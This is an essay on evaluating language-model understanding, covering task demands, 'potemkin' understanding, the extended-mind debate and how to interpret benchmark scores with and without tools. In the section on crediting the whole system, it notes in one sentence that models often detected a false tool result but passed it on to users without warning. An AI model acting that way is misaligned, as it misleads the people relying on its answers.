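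A claim that a model has a hidden ability is most convincing when someone names the obstacle, removes it and shows that the model then succeeds. Without that check, anyone could excuse any failure as a problem of performance rather than competence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that many cognitive scientists doubt that there is an absolute gap between the two.

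Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They use "task demand" to mean a challenge unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. To test grammar, they asked each model to choose the better of two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, without asking it the question. The Pythia and OLMo models they tested did little better than guessing when asked outright. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores.

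In another of their problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. A model was tested either by having it write its own answer or by checking whether it gave "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". Across the four abilities tested, the less demanding method of comparing probabilities tended to help small models more than large ones, although this pattern wasn't statistically significant for the trick problems. A small model's failure is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than the same failure in a large model.

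Choosing between two answers can also be too easy. A model that prefers $1.50 to $3 might be unable to work out $1.50 itself. Hu and Frank argue that a test with fewer demands is purer rather than more lenient, but this holds only if producing the answer isn't part of the ability being tested.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that when researchers apply the distinction to language models, they readily doubt that a success shows competence but seldom doubt that a failure shows a lack of it. Besides task demands, a competent model can fail because it lacks room to compute, as when a reasoning model has too few tokens to think with. It can also fail because processes inside the network interfere with each other. For example, small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) sometimes learned a general method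 but still did badly on new sums until they had lost the answers they had memorised.

### Explaining a procedure without following it

A contrary position is that someone who can explain a procedure but can't carry it out doesn't fully understand it. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Both chose 9.11, but when asked how to compare decimals, both correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare digits from left to right. Zhang calls this ability to explain "comprehension", because an observer would reasonably call it that in a person, but denies that it amounts to competence. The dispute with those who credit models with understanding for making correct choices is therefore partly about which word to use.

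Zhang traces the failure to three features of language models. A token such as "9.11" picks up associations from every context where it appears, including dates and software versions. The feed-forward parts of the network can't multiply exactly, so training fills them with memorised patterns. Training to predict the next word also treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked product as separate text, and nothing makes the model use one to guide the other.

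To test the last claim, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a sentence about an everyday situation. In the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, the instructions formed clusters well away from the other two forms. But this distance doesn't show that the representations can't affect each other. Instructions differ from equations in wording and purpose, so a network would probably represent them differently even if it used one to carry out the other.

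The argument about multiplication is also weaker than it seems. A model doesn't need exact arithmetic in every part if inexact parts can combine into an exact answer, as they did when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Zhang's analysis leaves out models that use tools or write out their reasoning, and treats both as ways around the limitation. GPT-5's 2,176-step running total is therefore consistent with the analysis and shows how far written reasoning can extend what a model can execute.

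Even the decimal example may be a failure of choice rather than execution. GPT-4o mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, so it may have chosen the wrong reading of the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's failure was one of choice, because it worked through the same comparison correctly when illustrating the method but didn't use that method when simply asked for the answer.

### When execution is part of the concept

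Whether a failure of execution matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank point out that in a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the task harder, while putting the sum into a story adds a task demand. In a test of whether a model can set up a calculation, the story is essential and the arithmetic is the incidental demand.

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to agree on this. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled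 alphabet requires a model to count positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

People also have to keep track of the steps, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf therefore think counting could explain the difference. If it does, a model that can run code should recover most of its score, and the code should show whether the model was looking for the right relation. A model that counts perfectly and still moves the wrong letter would support Lewis and Mitchell's view.

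One way to decide such cases is to use a problem that takes almost no computation. A model that gets the mean of a dozen seven-digit numbers wrong may still understand what a mean is. If it gives 5 as the mean of 2 and 4, the size of the numbers doesn't explain the error. Zhang's example is a good test by this standard, because 9.9 and 9.11 are short and being able to tell which of two decimals is larger is a large part of understanding decimals.

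Some concepts can't be split into understanding and a separate mechanical part that a tool could handle. Knowing what a maximum is mostly means being able to pick one out, at least from a short list. Understanding rhyme includes recognising words that rhyme, and a definition can't replace that.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between defining a concept and using it. They begin by asking why a short exam works for people. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept label every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If *F* is the set of interpretations that people might hold, a "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for any *f* in *F*,

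if *f* agrees with *f*\* on every question in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose the only common mistake people make about haiku is thinking the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. One question about that line would then identify every person who misunderstands haiku. But a model might misunderstand haiku in a stranger way, answering that question correctly and getting others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

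They show that a keystone is a valid test for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. A weaker condition is also enough, that every mistaken interpretation a model might hold is one a person might hold. Under this framework, the calculator analogy is uncertain because choosing the right operations in a few word problems may be a keystone for people but not for models.

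Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows how often the models failed these tasks after defining the concept correctly. The published classification rates are twice those in the table, because the researchers doubled them so that random guessing would have a failure rate of 100%.

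| | Wrong classifications | Faulty examples | Faulty edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

A correct definition was therefore poor evidence that these models could use a concept. The results don't establish that the mistakes were "potemkins", meaning mistakes no person would make. The main evidence for that is a set of examples the researchers consider inhuman, not people's scores on the same tasks. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy but still misjudge whether a Reddit post is an example of it, and some of the classification questions were of this kind. Rhyme adds another difficulty because the models process tokens and don't hear words.

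In another test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fit the concept. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and o3-mini at 1.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the problem is partly incoherence, since a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept would not produce these contradictions.

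They also had each model write new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because when a model disagrees with its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But an error isn't always a misunderstanding. In their example, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then didn't agree with its own answer, possibly because it lost count of the generations.

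The two tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about its own examples more than any model except GPT-4o, but had the lowest error rate in the grading test. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fairly consistent about its examples, but had the highest error rate in grading. If both tests measured the same lack of understanding, their rankings should agree more closely.

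### Crediting the whole system

A different answer is that the model and its tools understand together. The best-known argument for counting tools as part of the thinker is about people, and comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It discusses players of Tetris, who have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing a button and rotating the shape on the screen takes about 300. Players also use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should do the same when it happens outside.

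They extend the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember. Inga recalls that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. Since the notebook guides Otto's actions as memory guides Inga's, they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. The philosopher Gertler considers this more contentious than their other claim, that a calculator someone always carries could be part of that person's cognitive processing.

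The calculator is the closer parallel to a model with tools. Clark and Chalmers require reliable coupling, meaning that the resource is generally there when needed. A model whose software always supplies a calculator might meet this condition, but one given a calculator only for a benchmark would not. They also grant that the abilities a person carries everywhere are of interest in their own right, so even if we credit an ability to the model and its tools together, it is still worth asking what the model can do alone.

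In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that connecting an object to a thinker doesn't make what happens in the object thinking. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, describes the pencil as their most blatant example of a fallacy that they find throughout the literature on the extended mind. A supporter of the extended mind can answer that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. The claim is that the mathematician and pencil together do the thinking, which doesn't require the pencil itself to think.

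Zed Adams and Maher take a middle position in *Cognitive Spread*. (The pencil example comes from a different Adams, Fred.) They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but hold that cognition spreads across a system only if the whole system takes responsibility for the meaning of what it does. Many of the systems with faulty tools would probably fail this condition, since their models often detected a false result but passed it on to the user without a warning.

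Crediting the system makes sense for someone who only wants to know whether the model and its tools will give good answers together. It is less helpful as an account of understanding, because it can hide where the understanding came from. With the *stock_left* tool, for example, scoring the system would credit the machine with a decision that the programmer made.

### Imitation and recall

The most sceptical position is that even correct tool choices are imitation. School word problems follow a small number of patterns, and phrases such as "how many are left" usually go with subtraction. These patterns appear many times in the web text that models are trained on, so a model could choose the right tool for nearly every question in a benchmark by matching phrases to operations, without understanding what the operations do.

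Recall, however, differs from imitation. It returns a stored answer or a stored pairing of phrase and operation, so it fails when nothing similar is stored, while imitating a method can work on new cases. Millière and Rathkopf make this point about addition, arguing that a huge table of memorised sums wouldn't be competence because it couldn't handle a new sum, while a general method would count even if no person adds that way.

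Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning models do a kind of reasoning, even though they don't understand in the demanding philosophical sense. The models learned to imitate people thinking aloud, but they also try out steps, find errors in them and build on their own results. Kempt and Lavie expect this reasoning to be brittle because the models lack common sense and experience of the world. If Kempt and Lavie are right, a model could reason its way to the correct operations without understanding them. The sceptic then couldn't rule out reasoning by pointing to imitation, and tests would have to show how far the reasoning extends.

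### Four possible outcomes

The bakery problem shows what a single run can support. Each cell below gives a possible calculation, what it suggests and a rival explanation.

| | Executed correctly | Executed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Right operations** | 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74. The model can both set up and solve this problem. Or it recalled a similar one. | 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 64. The model understood the question and slipped in the sum. Or it copied a familiar pattern. |
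| **Wrong operations** | 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 = 62. The model can calculate but misunderstood the question. Or a distracting sentence or the call format got in the way. | 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 = 72. The model can do neither. Or a single obstacle, such as an unfamiliar format, hid both abilities. |

When a model has a reliable calculator, nearly every run falls in the left-hand column, however well the model calculates on its own. A test with tools therefore gives evidence mainly about the model's choice of operations. How much the right-hand column matters can also depend on what the test measures. The answer 64 is weak evidence against a model's grasp of the story, but it would count against the model in a test of subtraction.

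*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one success doesn't establish an ability and one failure doesn't rule it out. Asking more questions of the same kind may not help much. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that understands word problems chooses the right operations 95% of the time, while a model relying on recall does so on 90% of familiar problems and 30% of unfamiliar ones. A success on a familiar problem multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ten such successes multiply the odds by only 1.7, if the results are independent, while one success on an unfamiliar problem multiplies them by 3.2.

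An unfamiliar problem can lose this advantage if it requires a new skill. If a model that understands succeeds only 40% of the time because the problem also requires counting, a success multiplies the odds of understanding by just 1.3. The dispute over shuffled alphabets is about whether they added such a requirement.

### Tests that could tell understanding from recall

Changing the names in a familiar problem is a simple way to make it unfamiliar. GPT-4's collapse on the renamed Blocksworld puzzles is strong evidence that it relied on familiar wording. In later, harder planning tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its successes when random strings replaced the names, which is hard to explain as recall of familiar names. GPT-5 kept only 74%, which may be partly because it relied on recall and partly because meaningless strings are hard to keep track of.

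Tests that change tool names need more care, because a name can carry information that a model needs. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested did somewhat worse with damaged names or descriptions, but some of that loss was unavoidable, since no one can choose sensibly between tools whose purpose is hidden. A fair test would replace each name with a random code and keep an accurate description. A model that chooses by what the tools do should then perform about as well as before, while one that matches words in the question to words in the names should do much worse. A harder test would give the familiar names to the wrong tools and keep the descriptions accurate.

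An unfamiliar operation would be a stronger test of understanding. A prompt could define *a* ⊕ *b* as *a* + 2*b*, offer it as a tool, and describe a bakery that rates each day by the loaves sold plus twice the loaves returned. For 132 sold and 6 returned, the right call is 132 ⊕ 6, which gives 144. Reversing the inputs gives 270. The model can't have memorised this pairing of story and symbol, and the tool does the arithmetic. A wrong call would therefore be fairly good evidence that the model hadn't connected the definition with the story.

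A model could also estimate a result before seeing it. Before calling a calculator for 867 × 671, it might round to 900 × 700 and predict a product a little under 630,000. It should then be able to detect an error if the calculator returned 58,175,700 instead of the correct 581,757. The estimate needs some execution, but only with small numbers, and it would show whether the model can predict the approximate size of a product.

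A model can correctly predict the result of a wrong step, so this doesn't test whether multiplication was the right choice. A better test is to ask the model, before it writes any expression, whether the bakery has more or fewer loaves after the grocery returns six. If the model says "more" and then subtracts, it has failed to apply something it can state, much as models did in Mancoridis and colleagues' experiment.

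### Scores with and without tools

Developers often publish two scores for difficult benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. One is for the model alone and the other is for the model with tools, usually web search and a program interpreter. The score with tools does not necessarily measure planning, and the difference between the two scores does not necessarily measure weak execution.

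Results on PyMath, the competition problems that revealed Tool-Induced Myopia, show why this is unsafe. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.4%. Suppose the interpreter made execution flawless and left every plan unchanged. Then o4-mini had the right plan for 64.4% of the problems and could execute 45.1/64.4, or 70%, of those plans by itself. For GPT-4.1 mini, whose accuracy fell from 30.0% to 28.7%, the same calculation gives 105%, which is impossible. Unless that small drop is due to chance, at least one of the assumptions is false for that model. Access to code probably changes the plans, since it makes searching through cases attractive.

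The difference between the scores is also a net figure:

score with tools − score without tools = share gained − share lost.

The 19.3-point gain for o4-mini could mean that it newly solved 19.3% of the problems and lost none or, at the extreme, that it newly solved 54.9% and lost 35.6%. Losses do happen, as on the easy problems where access to tools made Gemini 3 less accurate. Question-by-question results would show how many answers changed in each direction.

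Some tools do part of the planning, and a web search may find the answer already worked out. A gain from search on an exam of expert knowledge could therefore come from facts the model lacked, better evidence or a published solution. Runs with tools may also involve more turns and more written reasoning, which can raise scores even when the tools add nothing. Giving the model the same token limit when it runs without tools would remove part of this advantage.

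A small difference is just as ambiguous. The model may need no help, it may use the tools badly, or the tools may not suit the questions. A model that scores low alone and high with a calculator may still understand the questions, like the person who needed a calculator to get 74. To find out whether it does, someone would have to read its tool calls and then give it problems whose patterns it couldn't have learned.
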